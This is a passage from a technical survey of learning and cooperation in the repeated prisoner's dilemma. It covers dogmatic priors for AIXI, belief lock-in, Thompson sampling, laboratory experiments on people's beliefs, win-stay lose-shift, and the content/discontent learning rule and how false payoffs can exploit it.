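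Leike and Hutter turn this fear into a general theorem about AIXI, an idealised Bayesian agent that considers every computable environment. AIXI gives each environment a positive prior probability, usually a higher one if a shorter program can generate it. Program length depends on the programming language, so there are many such priors. All of them contain a grain of truth if the real environment is computable.

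Leike and Hutter start with any computable policy, such as "always defect", and any ordinary prior of this kind. They then put most of the weight on one special environment. This environment behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts as long as the agent follows the policy. After the first deviation, it gives a reward of 0 forever, which they call hell. The special environment gets 1/(1 + ε) of the total weight and the ordinary prior gets the remaining ε/(1 + ε), where ε is a small positive number.

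The rewards here lie between 0 and 1, so we divide the running game's payoffs by 3, which makes the reward for mutual defection 1/3 per round. With ε = 0.1, the agent puts 91% of its belief in the special environment, where cooperating yields 0, and 9% in the ordinary prior. Even if cooperating yielded the maximum reward of 1 in every round under the ordinary prior, its expected reward would be only 0.09 per round. The expected reward from defecting is about 1/3 per round, provided the agent expects to keep getting its current reward, so it defects.

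As long as the agent follows the policy, the special environment and the ordinary prior make the same predictions, so nothing it observes lowers the 91% probability it gives the special environment. The agent deviates only if it comes to expect less than ε from the policy, when deviating would sacrifice very little. The theorem holds for any computable policy, regardless of the discount factor.

Leike and Hutter's theorem shows that such priors exist, not that they are common, and one can object that they built this one to produce bad behavior and that nobody would choose it. But the theorem does show a difference between predicting and acting. For a pure predictor, switching to another programming language changes the number of errors by at most a constant, because the predictor sees what happens next whatever it guessed. An agent sees only the consequences of its own actions, so a bad prior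 can affect it forever.

Leike and Hutter also show that every policy is Pareto-optimal in the class of all computable environments, so Pareto optimality can't be used to tell good policies from bad ones there. They compare policies across environments, much as Arunachaleswaran and colleagues compare algorithms across opponents.

### Deviation as evidence of a bad world

AIXI treats its own choices as coming from outside the world. Meulemans and colleagues study embedded agents, which treat themselves as part of the world. Each of an embedded agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe and predicts both what the agent will observe and what it will do, so the agent's own actions can be evidence about which universe it is in. This can help embedded agents cooperate with agents like themselves, but it can also make dogmatic beliefs worse.

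Suppose an embedded agent considers two possible universes. In the good one (90% probability), its partner would respond to cooperation by cooperating, and the agent cooperates by chance in one round out of 100,000. In the bad one, the agent's first cooperative move brings it a payoff of 0 forever, and it cooperates in one round out of 1,000. The agent defects almost all the time in both universes, so 100 rounds of defection lower the probability of the bad one only from 10% to about 9%.

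An ordinary Bayesian agent with these weights would assign a 10% probability to disaster. If it is very patient, cooperating is worth about 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 per round, compared with 1 for defecting, so it runs the test. The embedded agent also conditions on its own action. Cooperation is a hundred times as likely in the bad universe, so conditional on cooperating, the probability of that universe rises to 92%. Cooperating is then worth only about 0.17 per round, so the agent keeps defecting, even though it would have to cooperate to find out that it lives in the good universe.

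Meulemans and colleagues prove that for every environment and every set of deterministic policies, there are beliefs under which each agent is playing a best response and sees nothing that contradicts its beliefs. For example, a player might keep cooperating with an opponent that always defects because it is convinced that defecting would bring disaster. The theorem also covers ordinary Bayesian agents, provided they are uncertain about their rewards. Without that uncertainty, Kalai and Lehrer's results rule out such extreme cases.

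A prior can also lead agents out of mutual defection without a deliberate test, if its hypotheses differ in how confidently they predict defection. In another example from the same paper, two agents care only about the current round. Each gives probability α to an environment that always copies its move in the same round, and spreads the rest over ordinary policies. When an agent defects, the copying hypothesis predicts with certainty that the other will too, so each round of mutual defection raises that hypothesis's probability relative to the others. In the running game, such an agent cooperates once it considers copying more likely than not.

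Whether the copying hypothesis gains enough weight depends on m, the share of the ordinary policies' weight held by policies that always defect against a defector. The agents eventually cooperate if α exceeds m/(1 + m). With α = 0.1, they cooperate if m is 0.05 but defect forever if m is 0.2. The copying hypothesis is false, since the partner is a separate agent, but the agents never see evidence against it because they have the same prior and therefore switch to cooperating in the same round.

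### Thompson sampling

The agents in these examples already explore when they expect the information to be worth the reward they give up to get it. To escape belief lock-in, they have to explore more than that. Leike and Hutter mention adding a separate exploration component or making the agent optimistic. A third option is Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again.

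In the first example, with γ = 0.9 and p = 0.05, a Thompson sampler draws the responsive hypothesis about once in 20 draws. It then cooperates, and if its partner is responsive, they escape mutual defection. By the agent's own beliefs, this test has a negative expected value of 0.05 × 9 − 1 = −0.55. Under the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.1, the sampler ignores the threat of hell in about one draw out of 11.

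In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) proves that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal if the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, meaning that its value converges to that of the best policy. If the agent can also always recover from its mistakes, its average regret per round tends to zero.

Leike also addresses the circularity in the grain-of-truth condition. The thesis uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the device. With it, the thesis constructs a large class of policies that includes the strategies of agents who reason about that same class. Agents that use Thompson sampling over this class converge to approximate Nash equilibria in any unknown computable environment they share. Mutual defection remains one of those equilibria, so convergence doesn't ensure cooperation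 either.

Random exploration can also destroy cooperation. Suppose a Thompson sampler is cooperating with a grim-trigger player and assigns a 5% probability to the hypothesis that its partner would cooperate whatever happens. Steady cooperation never refutes this hypothesis. The chance that the agent has drawn it at least once is just over half after 14 draws and about 99.4% after 100. When the agent draws it, the best response is to defect, and a single defection lowers its payoff from 2 to 1 for ever. An agent that maximised its expected payoff with the same beliefs would have gone on cooperating.

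Leike's result on regret doesn't cover this case, because the agent can't recover from its mistake. Asymptotic optimality still holds, since defecting is the best response once the partner has started to punish. Meulemans and colleagues point out that the same is true when exploration incapacitates an agent, because every policy is optimal once the agent's actions can't affect the world. They regard finding a way to explore that overcomes dogmatic beliefs without such risks as an open problem.

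### Commitments made too early

An agent can also tie itself to an early belief by making a binding commitment. Evidence can still arrive, unlike in belief lock-in, but the commitment prevents the agent from using it. Kosoy and Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, discussed this in the comments on Finnveden's post. Kosoy had suggested that agents might make commitments to handle cases where others respond to what the agent would have done in circumstances that never arose. Demski worried that an agent would make "stupid precommitments" before it had learned enough about the world, and suffer from them forever.

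Kosoy replied that commitments have to expire after a finite time. This fits Kosoy's preference for judging learners as γ goes to 1. A bad commitment that lasts 100 rounds affects 9.5% of the total payoff weight at γ = 0.999 and 1% at γ = 0.9999. For a commitment of any fixed length, this share goes to zero as γ goes to 1.

A temporary commitment can still last long enough to influence others. In the running game, grim trigger commits a player to punish a defection forever, but at γ = 0.9 a threat to defect for two rounds is enough to deter defection. A defector gains 1 at once and then loses 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 in discounted payoffs. If a misunderstanding sets off the punishment, both players lose two rounds of cooperation instead of all future cooperation.

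Demski agreed that expiry generally works, but made an exception for games in which players race to commit. If the first player to make a binding demand gets the better deal, both have a reason to commit before they know much about each other. Demski also hoped to avoid an arbitrary cutoff, and Kosoy suggested that the agent might choose any finite cutoff as it goes along. Demski then noted a trade-off in related schemes, where an agent thinks for a limited time before it fixes its policy. An agent that thinks less first appears to benefit more from being committed, but takes longer to behave sensibly at all.

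Kosoy acknowledged that expiry does not help if the environment contains a trap. A grim-trigger partner is such a trap, because a commitment to defect for even one round permanently ends its cooperation.

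## How early beliefs shape people's play in repeated games

Studying people is the easiest way to check whether first beliefs last in practice, because researchers can ask them what they expect. Economists have had people play the repeated prisoner's dilemma for money since the 1970s, and some recent experiments also pay players for accurate predictions about their partners.

### Random endings and new partners

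Laboratory games cannot go on forever, so experimenters end them at random. After each round, a computer continues the game with a fixed probability, known to every subject, that serves as the discount factor γ. When a game ends, each subject starts a new one with another anonymous partner, and a session can include dozens of games.

These new partners make belief lock-in less likely. In the earlier example, each agent saw only how its one partner behaved towards a defector. In the laboratory, both players choose their first move at the same time, so even a subject who always defects learns how many partners open with cooperation. But that subject never learns whether those partners would have kept cooperating, or whether a partner who opened with defection would have cooperated in return.

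### When experience corrects pessimism and when it confirms it

In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) had 266 students play between 23 and 77 games each. The temptation payoff was 50, the punishment 25 and the sucker's payoff 12. The reward for mutual cooperation was 32, 40 or 48, and γ was 1/2 or 3/4. If we rescale the payoffs so that R = 2 and P = 1, as in the running game, the temptation is 4.57, 2.67 or 2.09, respectively.

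For each version, they calculated how likely a partner must be to play grim trigger, rather than always defect, for grim trigger to earn more than always defecting. In the running game, this threshold is (1 − γ)/γ, the same as the threshold for testing a partner. The last two columns show how often subjects cooperated in the first round.

| Reward | γ | Threshold | First game | All games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
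| 32 | 1/2 | Grim trigger never earns more | 34% | 10% |
| 40 | 1/2 | 72% | 54% | 19% |
| 48 | 1/2 | 38% | 57% | 39% |
| 32 | 3/4 | 81% | 34% | 26% |
| 40 | 3/4 | 27% | 37% | 61% |
| 48 | 3/4 | 16% | 57% | 85% |

Subjects' first beliefs mattered less than whether initial cooperation was above the threshold that made cooperating worthwhile. With a reward of 40, subjects with γ = 1/2 cooperated more in their first game than those with γ = 3/4 (54% versus 37%), but far less over the whole session. Cooperation spread at γ = 3/4 because 37% was above the threshold, but collapsed at γ = 1/2, where 54% was too low. The version with a reward of 48 and γ = 1/2 doesn't fit this pattern, because cooperation started above the threshold and still declined.

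In every version, subjects were also 7 to 34 percentage points more likely to open with cooperation if their previous partner had done so. One would expect this if they were updating their beliefs about the group, although Dal Bó and Fréchette note that other psychological explanations are possible.

With a reward of 32 and γ = 3/4, mutual cooperation was an equilibrium and would have earned each player 32 a round instead of 25. But a subject needed to be 81% confident that a partner would cooperate for cooperating to be worthwhile, and only about a quarter of partners opened with cooperation. Subjects who expected most partners to defect were right, and defecting was their best response. They could stay trapped in mutual defection without any false belief, because if they had tested their expectation by cooperating, they would usually have found it confirmed.

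A low threshold didn't guarantee success either. Of the nine sessions with a threshold below one half, six had more cooperation in the last game than in the first, and three had less.

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data on 2,415 subjects from 15 papers. Where the threshold was below one half, 54% of subjects cooperated in the opening round of their first game, 56% in that of their seventh and 63% in that of their fifteenth. In the other games, including one-shot games, the rates were 36%, 16% and 20%. The gap widened mostly because people gave up on cooperation where it paid badly. The comparison with game 15 is rougher because fewer than half of the subjects played that many games.

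One experiment in the pooled data, by Duffy and Ochs, used payoffs equivalent to the running game's with γ = 0.9, where the threshold is 11%. By the seventh game, about 70% of its subjects cooperated in the first round. Patience seems to help people in a dilemma where it did not help Q-learners, but its full effect appears only with experience. In a somewhat milder dilemma, by the survey's estimates, raising γ from about 0.1 to 0.9 increases first-round cooperation by 13 percentage points in the first game and by 61 points in the fifteenth.

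### What subjects expect from their partners

Cooperation rates are only indirect evidence of beliefs. Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2022) asked subjects about their beliefs directly in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, an experimental paper with the same title as Nachbar's theoretical one. Their 302 subjects played with payoffs of 63, 51, 39 and 22. Rescaled to match the running game, these are T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = −0.42, so only the sucker's payoff differs, and it is worse. About half the subjects played games of exactly eight rounds. The rest played games that continued with probability 7/8 after each round and so lasted eight rounds on average.

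The first four games included no questions about beliefs, so that the questions wouldn't affect how subjects first approached the game. From then on, after choosing a move but before seeing the partner's, each subject stated the probability that the partner would cooperate. More accurate answers raised the subject's chance of a bonus.

Subjects' beliefs about cooperation were accurate on average. In games with random endings, their average beliefs over the first eight rounds were within two percentage points of actual cooperation rates. Subjects who cooperated in the first round and met a defector lowered their estimate of the chance of cooperation in the next round by more than 40 points on average. After seven rounds of mutual cooperation, subjects put the chance of cooperation in the eighth above 95% if the ending was random, but below 60% if they knew the eighth round was the last.

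Subjects were too pessimistic about cooperation in the first round of games with random endings. Late in the sessions, slightly more than 80% of them cooperated in that round, but the average forecast was 11 percentage points too low. The gap was about 6 points in the second round and almost zero in the third. Subjects became more optimistic from one game to the next, but cooperation was rising too, and their beliefs didn't catch up.

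This pessimism was too mild to trap most people in defection. With these payoffs and γ = 7/8, grim trigger earns more than always defecting if the partner is at least 19% likely to play grim trigger too. The average forecast of first-round cooperation was around 70%. But individual beliefs varied widely. Among subjects who put the chance of first-round cooperation above one half, 94% cooperated, compared with 39% of those who put it below.

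### Beliefs that mutual cooperation never tests

Aoyagi and colleagues also estimated what subjects believed about their partners' whole strategies. They grouped subjects by the strategy that best matched their moves, then looked for the mixture of strategies that best explained each group's forecasts. For example, a subject who expects a partner to cooperate after mutual cooperation, but to defect after a single defection, seems to believe the partner is playing grim trigger.

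In games with random endings, players who used different strategies held very different beliefs about others, and most chose a strategy that was close to optimal given those beliefs. Grim-trigger players thought that 80% of others also played grim trigger, while tit-for-tat players put that share at 28%. The estimated share was only 18%. Players who cooperate steadily never test these beliefs, so the beliefs stay locked in, which in this case protects cooperation.

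In games with a known last round, partners reveal their plans by defecting near the end. Between the early and late games of this kind, the average weight subjects gave to a strategy that starts defecting in round 7 rose from 6% to 30%, and beliefs about strategies became more accurate overall. In games with random endings, accuracy hardly changed. Lock-in predicts this difference but may not fully explain it, since behaviour was also changing more in the fixed-length games and subjects there had more to learn.

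The permanent defectors are harder to explain. They made up about a tenth of the subjects in games with random endings, and the estimates suggest that they expected everyone else to always defect as well. Given that belief, defection was optimal. But they could see that most partners cooperated on the first move, so a lack of evidence can't explain why they would keep believing this. They may have discounted what they saw, or the estimate may be too extreme, as it is based on only about 14 people.

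### First beliefs after 24 games

To find out how long a person's initial belief lasts, researchers have to measure it before the person meets any partners. Gill and Rosokha did this with 394 students in *Beliefs, Learning, and Personality in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022), using the same payoffs as Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiment and γ = 3/4. The students first practised alone, playing both sides. They then played 25 games. At the start of each, they chose one of ten strategies, including permanent defection, grim trigger and tit-for-tat, and a computer played it for them. In the first and last games, they also estimated what share of the other students had chosen each strategy.

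Many subjects started with little idea of what to expect. In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, a later analysis of the same data, Gill and Rosokha (2026) sorted subjects into groups with similar beliefs. In the first game, 187 subjects were in groups that considered all ten strategies about equally likely, but by the last game only 113 were. Other groups started with much stronger beliefs, such as giving at least half the weight to permanent defection or to unconditional cooperation.

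On average, subjects' first beliefs matched actual behaviour quite well. The largest error was among subjects whose reward for mutual cooperation was only 32, who were too optimistic about how often others would cooperate. When the reward was 48, subjects' beliefs were about right.

Gill and Rosokha measured optimism by how often a subject expected other subjects to cooperate with one another. In the first game, beliefs accounted for 36% of the variation in how cooperative subjects' strategies were. These early beliefs still predicted behaviour in later games, even among subjects who had made the same first move, had similar recent experiences and scored alike on personality tests. A subject who initially expected 80% cooperation was about 14 percentage points more likely to open a later game with cooperation than one who expected 40%.

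The beliefs themselves partly persisted. Under similar controls, about 41% of an initial difference in optimism remained in the last game, so the 40-point gap in the example would shrink to about 16 points. Experience also had a strong effect. Subjects whose partners had chosen strategies that were 10 points more cooperative on average ended up about 8 points more optimistic. Beliefs also became more accurate over time.

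This persistence doesn't show that subjects lacked evidence, because a Bayesian learner with a firm prior would also move only part of the way towards what it observed. Lasting differences in character that the tests missed could also have affected both the first and the last answers. But if subjects stated their beliefs carelessly, the random errors would make those beliefs look less persistent than they were.

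### Personality and incentives

Payoffs had a large effect on final beliefs, apparently through experience. Subjects with a reward of 48 ended up much more optimistic than those with a reward of 32, but the difference almost disappeared once Gill and Rosokha accounted for subjects' initial beliefs and strategies and how cooperative their partners had been.

Of the personality traits measured, only trust reliably predicted later cooperation. Trusting subjects were no more optimistic or cooperative than others in the first game, so the effect came from how they learned, not from a lasting first belief. Subjects with high trust responded more than twice as strongly to differences among relatively cooperative partners as to differences among relatively uncooperative ones. Subjects with low trust showed the reverse pattern, responding about six times as strongly to differences among uncooperative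 partners. Two people could therefore start with the same belief, see the same behaviour and still diverge. The overall effect was small, with an increase of one standard deviation in trust raising cooperation by about two percentage points.

Personality or social preferences may matter more for people whose actions don't fit their beliefs. About a tenth of the subjects in the random-ending games of Aoyagi and colleagues seemed to cooperate unconditionally and to expect others mostly to do the same. With such beliefs, they would have earned more by defecting, so they may have cared about their partners' earnings. But Reuben and Suetens (2011), who compared the same person's choices when the game would continue and when it would not, found that the most common motive for cooperating in repeated games was strategic.

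People sometimes fail to cooperate even when they have correct beliefs about their partners. In *Facing the Grim Truth* (2021), Duffy and colleagues told subjects that they were playing against a robot programmed to use grim trigger. Subjects knew how the robot would respond, yet often failed to choose the best response.

### Lucky and unlucky starts

Random endings let researchers separate the effects of early experience from those of personality and incentives. Some groups' first games last longer than others' by chance, even though the payoffs and γ are the same. *Match length realization and cooperation in indefinitely repeated games* (Mengel, Orlandi and Weidenholzer, 2022) uses this variation in 103 sessions from Dal Bó and Fréchette's pooled data. It counts a session as having a long start if more than two thirds of the games in its first third lasted at least as long as the theoretical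 median.

Subjects who had a long start opened 46% of their remaining games with cooperation, compared with 32% for other subjects. Adjusting for payoffs and γ reduces the difference to about 10 percentage points on average. The difference is larger when cooperation requires little confidence in the partner. The estimates imply a difference of about 19 points for the running game at γ = 0.9, and none when the required confidence is about 76%. Cooperation in the last third of a session depended at least as much on early games as on games in the middle third.

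Subjects already know γ, so they learn nothing about it from the length of a game. Mengel and colleagues suggest that longer games make people more optimistic about the benefits of conditional cooperation, and that people learn most from their first games. This is strong evidence that early experience has lasting effects, but not that each person's beliefs become fixed. Everyone in a session plays games of the same length, so subjects who start with long games later meet partners who also started with long games. If those partners cooperate more, they keep providing new evidence for the optimism that the first games created.

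## Rules that keep searching until everyone is satisfied

Learners depend less on a lucky start or an optimistic prior if they keep searching while anyone is doing badly. Win-stay, lose-shift is the simplest rule of this kind. Unless someone makes a mistake, two players who use it never spend more than one round at a time in mutual defection. But they have to know in advance which payoffs count as good. More general rules don't require this knowledge, but they take longer.

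### One mistake and the way back

Suppose two win-stay, lose-shift players are cooperating in the running game, and Column defects by mistake.

| Round | Row | Column | Payoffs | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Defects by mistake | 0, 3 | Row shifts, Column stays |
| 2 | Defects | Defects | 1, 1 | Both shift |
| 3 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 2, 2 | Both stay |

Row loses 3 in total from the mistake. Column breaks even, gaining 1 in the first round and losing 1 in the second. If each player errs in 1% of rounds, both average about 1.97. Two tit-for-tat players average only 1.5, however rare their mistakes are, according to a formula in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2007).

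Tit-for-tat had won Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, where nobody made mistakes. Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat...*, simulated populations of players with many probabilistic strategies, under mutation and selection. To their surprise, win-stay, lose-shift did better than tit-for-tat. They explained that it corrects mistakes and exploits unconditional cooperators. A win-stay, lose-shift player who accidentally defects against an unconditional cooperator gets 3 and keeps defecting. Tit-for-tat players don't exploit unconditional cooperators, so these can spread by chance until there are enough of them for defectors to spread too.

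Win-stay, lose-shift does badly against a permanent defector. It cooperates in every second round, so in the running game it averages 0.5, half the minimax payoff, while the defector averages 2. Two win-stay, lose-shift players also earn 2 each when they play each other, so a player who faces win-stay, lose-shift loses nothing by always defecting.

Imhof and colleagues show that this tie marks a threshold. They study the donation game, with benefit b and cost c, in large populations that can contain permanent defectors, unconditional cooperators, tit-for-tat players and win-stay, lose-shift players. Win-stay, lose-shift takes over if b is more than twice c, and permanent defection takes over if it is less. At the running game's ratio of exactly 2, they calculate that a population of 10,000 consists of permanent defectors about 92% of the time and of win-stay, lose-shift players about 6% of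 the time. At a ratio of 2.5, the figure for win-stay, lose-shift rises to about 97%. The result at 2 depends on which strategies are available. When they add a generous tit-for-tat that forgives one defection in ten, it prevails about two thirds of the time.

People seem to use a more careful version of win-stay, lose-shift. The forum post *The Pavlov Strategy* describes a 1996 experiment by Wedekind and Milinski in which 70% of subjects played much like this strategy, except that they eventually recognised permanent defectors and stopped cooperating with them.

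### Benchmarks and moods

Win-stay, lose-shift needs a threshold between good and bad payoffs, but in an unfamiliar game the right threshold may be unknown. *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning* (Marden, Young and Pao, 2011) introduces a payoff-based rule for this situation. Its main example is a wind farm, where each turbine's settings affect the power of other turbines in ways that engineers understand poorly. The aim is to maximise total power, although no turbine has information about what the others are doing.

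The rule requires payoffs that are at least 0 and below 1. Each agent keeps a benchmark action, a benchmark payoff and a mood, which is either content or discontent. There are two parameters: a small number ε, and a constant c that is larger than the number of players n. In every round:

1. A content agent repeats its benchmark action with probability 1 − ε^c and otherwise tries a different action. A discontent agent picks any of its actions with equal probability.
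2. If a content agent has played its benchmark action and received its benchmark payoff, nothing changes.
3. In all other cases, the agent takes the action it has just played and the payoff u it has just received as its new benchmarks. It is then content with probability ε^(1−u) and discontent otherwise.

To apply the rule to the running game, we divide the payoffs by 4, so 3, 2, 1 and 0 become 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. With ε = 0.0001, a searching agent accepts these payoffs with probability 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, so it usually stays discontent even after receiving the best payoff in the game.

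Suppose both players are content with mutual cooperation and Row tries defecting. Row's payoff rises to 0.75, and Row accepts it one time in ten. Column's payoff drops to 0, which almost certainly makes Column discontent, so Column starts to play at random. This changes Row's payoff, so even if Row had accepted the 0.75, it soon becomes discontent too, and both are searching again. Because a player can't keep the gain from defecting, mutual cooperation can last even though it is not an equilibrium of the single round.

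*Learning efficient Nash equilibria in distributed systems* (Pradelski and Young, 2012) presents an earlier rule of the same family, which selects the best outcome among the Nash equilibria of the single round. In the running example, mutual defection is the only such equilibrium, so the rule selects it.

### The theorem and its proof

Marden and colleagues assume that the game is interdependent, meaning that for every combination of actions, every group that leaves out at least one player can alter the payoff of someone outside it by changing its own actions. The running game qualifies because each player's move changes the other's payoff by 2.

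They prove that in an interdependent game, a state is stochastically stable exactly when the actions maximise the players' total payoff, every player is content, and each player's benchmark payoff equals the payoff they get from those actions. As ε goes to zero, the players spend nearly all their time in such states. An outcome with the largest total is Pareto-optimal, since a change that helped one player and hurt nobody would raise the total.

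The proof uses the number of factors of ε in each change's probability, called its resistance. An event with a probability of about ε^r has resistance r. Probabilities multiply along a chain of events, so resistances add.

When ε is zero, nobody experiments and nobody accepts a new payoff. Play then settles only if everyone is content and keeps receiving their benchmark payoff, or if everyone is discontent. A mixture cannot last because the discontent players move at random and, by interdependence, eventually change the payoff of a content player, who becomes discontent as well.

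For small positive ε, one experiment is enough to upset a content state, so leaving it has resistance c. To move from a state where everyone is discontent to a content state, each player must accept its payoff there. Accepting a payoff u has resistance 1 − u, so the total for all n players is n − W, where W is the sum of their payoffs.

Now pick one resting state as a target and draw one arrow out of every other resting state, so that all routes lead to the target. Add up the resistances of the arrows and look for the arrangement with the smallest sum. Young had proved in 1993 that the stochastically stable states are the targets with the lowest such sum. Here the best arrangement sends every other content state to general discontent, and from there to the target. With K content states, the sum is

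c(K − 1) + n − W.

Only the total payoff W depends on the target, so the states with the largest W have the smallest sum and are selected. When the target is general discontent, the sum is cK, which is larger because c exceeds n.

In the running game, K = 4 and n = 2. With c = 3, the sum is 10 for mutual cooperation, 10.25 for each outcome in which one player exploits the other, 10.5 for mutual defection and 12 for general discontent.

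Without interdependence, a stochastically stable outcome may not have the largest total payoff, as a counterexample from the same paper shows. Row gets 1/2 from action A and 1/4 from action B, whatever Column does. Column gets 1/4 if both choose A, 3/4 if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. The total is largest, at 1, when both choose B. But Column cannot make Row discontent, so Row can settle on A by itself, and Column's best reply is A. Both choosing A is stochastically stable here, although its total is only 3/4.

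### How long the search takes

The sums also show how the players divide their time when ε is small. An outcome whose sum is g higher than that of mutual cooperation occurs about ε^g times as often. With ε = 0.0001, the relative frequencies are about 1 for mutual cooperation, 0.1 for each kind of exploitation and 0.01 for mutual defection, so both players cooperate about 83% of the time. With ε = 0.00000001, both cooperate about 98% of the time.

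The smaller ε is, the longer players take to reach mutual cooperation. Two discontent players both happen to cooperate in a quarter of rounds, and each then accepts with probability √ε. Both therefore accept in the same round with probability ε/4, which is one in 40,000 when ε = 0.0001. One player may also accept first. That player keeps cooperating and stays content until the other defects, which on average gives the other player one more chance to accept. Since either player can accept first, including these cases triples the rate. Discontent players therefore take about 13,000 rounds on average to settle on mutual cooperation with ε = 0.0001, and about 130 million with ε = 0.00000001.

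Content players, by contrast, hardly ever move. With ε = 0.0001 and c = 3, an experiment occurs about once in 500 billion rounds. The long-run shares are averages over many of the periods between experiments, but any real pair of players will see only the first, so for them 83% is the chance of settling on cooperation. A patient player doesn't gain much either. If both players start discontent, one with γ = 0.9999 gives about half its total weight to rounds of random search, where the average payoff is 1.5.

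The rule does worse in larger games. Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin (2025), in *Achieving Pareto Optimality in Games via Single-bit Feedback*, tried it on a game with ten agents, two actions each and random payoffs. Even with the best ε they could find, the agents spent a negligible share of 10 billion rounds at the optimum, and their total payoff was about 11% below the optimal total on average. Lowering ε during play does not solve the problem. For a related rule, *Improved Trial and Error Learning for Random Games* (2025) finds that play converges only if ε shrinks no faster than a power of the number of rounds, and calls the resulting speed "not very fast in practice".

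Agents do much better when they can communicate a little. In Kiremitci and colleagues' method, all agents play at random for a fixed trial period. After each round, every agent broadcasts a single bit, which means "content" with probability ε^(1−u). Each agent counts how often it was playing each of its actions when everyone signalled content, and after the trial period it permanently plays the action with the highest count. If the best outcome is unique and ε is small enough, the total shortfall grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

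In the running game, even ε = 0.1 would work. Both players would signal content in about 6% of rounds, and each would have cooperated in 64% of those, so a thousand rounds would usually be enough for them to choose cooperation. But the scheme relies on honest signals, and the agents no longer react to anything after the trial period, so a player who then switched to defection would get 3 in every round.

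### When the largest total is exploitation

In the variant with T = 5, the players' payoffs total 5 when one exploits the other and 4 when both cooperate, so the rule of Marden and colleagues selects exploitation. The exploiter gets 5 and the exploited player gets 0, although the exploited player could secure 1 by defecting. In theory the roles switch over time and both players average 2.5, but with the same ε and c as before, the first player to be exploited could expect to wait hundreds of billions of rounds for the switch.

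The single-bit method has a partial remedy. Each agent can set a minimum payoff and never signal that it is content when it receives that amount or less. If both set the minimum at 1, only mutual cooperation allows both to signal that they are content in this variant.

When the designer rescales the players' payoffs to the range from 0 to 1, they implicitly choose an exchange rate between those payoffs. The rule also depends on this exchange rate, unlike Pareto optimality.

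### Demski's generalised Pavlov

In the forum post *Pavlov Generalizes*, Demski interprets the content and discontent rule as a general version of win-stay, lose-shift, also known as Pavlov. Under both rules, an agent repeats its last action when things are going well and changes it when they are not, so it only needs to know its own payoffs. Tit-for-tat instead copies the other player, which is easy in the prisoner's dilemma but hard to carry over to other games, because the agent would have to work out what cooperation and defection mean in each one. To do that, it would have to tell the other agents apart from their surroundings, infer what they want, find a norm that all could accept and check who has kept to it.

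The two approaches also put different pressure on a partner. Tit-for-tat punishes the partner, while a Pavlov-type agent only becomes erratic. According to Demski, others can therefore steer a Pavlov-type agent mainly by offering it something good.

Demski finds the theorem surprisingly strong but the behaviour it describes not very good, because the agents search for so long. Win-stay, lose-shift is quick because its user already knows that 2 is a reasonable payoff in the running game. Making agents content as soon as they get what they can fairly expect could speed up the general rule in the same way. But then what Demski calls a "bully" could make high payoffs seem impossible and teach the agents to accept low ones.

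A larger ε creates the same danger. The table shows what happens in the running game when an agent meets a copy of itself or a permanent defector. The figures for copies are approximations for small ε and are least accurate in the first row.

| ε | Share of time copies cooperate | Rounds for copies to find cooperation | Rounds to settle against a defector | Chance of settling on being exploited |
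|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 58% | 130 | 48 | 24% |
| 0.0001 | 83% | 13,000 | 1,800 | 9% |
| 0.00000001 | 98% | 130 million | 2 million | 1% |

An agent with ε = 0.01 is fairly quick, but one time in four it becomes content with cooperating while the defector earns 3 a round. With a tiny ε this hardly ever happens, but the agent also stops influencing its partners. While it plays at random, its partner earns 2 a round by defecting and only 1 by cooperating, and few partners will care how it might behave millions of rounds later. Demski would choose a moderate ε and accept that the agents sometimes settle on a poor outcome.

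Noisy payoffs also cause difficulty, because a content agent may reconsider whenever its payoff changes. Demski suggests averaging payoffs over batches of rounds and calls this a hack. *Distributed Learning in the Presence of Disturbances* (2016) proves a version of the theorem for payoffs with random disturbances, if the disturbances are independent and come from a finite set.

### A single player who doesn't follow the rule

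The theorem assumes that everyone uses the same rule. Shah and Marden (2026), in *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, ask what happens if one player doesn't.

If the deviant moves at random, the others never settle, because their payoffs keep changing. In the running game, a learner with such a partner also keeps playing at random and averages 1.5, though it could average 2 by always defecting. If the deviant always cooperates, the learner ends up exploiting it nearly all the time as ε goes to zero. That outcome is still Pareto-optimal but no longer has the largest total. Shah and Marden prove that no payoff-based rule guarantees the largest total in every interdependent game when one player moves at random or never changes its action.

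A player can also profit by making itself harder to satisfy than the others. Suppose it becomes content with probability ε^(b(1−u)) and picks a larger b than they do. Shah and Marden show that the players then maximise a weighted total in which this player's payoff counts for more. In their prisoner's dilemma, T, R, P and S are in the proportion 8, 5, 2 and 0. If one player doubles its b, mutual cooperation scores 2 × 5 + 5 = 15, but exploiting the other scores 2 × 8 + 0 = 16, so the player with the larger b gets to exploit its partner. It could not have achieved this by always defecting, because the partner would have learned to defect too.

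They prove that the problem affects every payoff-based rule that maximises the total. A player can follow the rule faithfully but feed it false payoffs. In the running game, with payoffs divided by 4, suppose Row enters 0.9 when it gets 0.75, 0.02 for 0.5, 0.01 for 0.25 and 0 for 0, while Column's payoffs stay the same. The apparent total is then 0.52 for mutual cooperation, 0.75 if Column exploits Row, 0.26 for mutual defection and 0.9 if Row exploits Column. A rule that maximises the total in every interdependent game must therefore lead the players to the outcome where Row exploits Column. Column cannot detect this, because it sees only its own payoffs, which would be the same if Row's false payoffs were real.

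This objection is serious when agents have different owners but minor for a wind farm, where one operator programs all the turbines. There is a separate dispute about whether a learning rule should have to reach efficient outcomes when it plays copies of itself.

### Searching among strategies for the whole game

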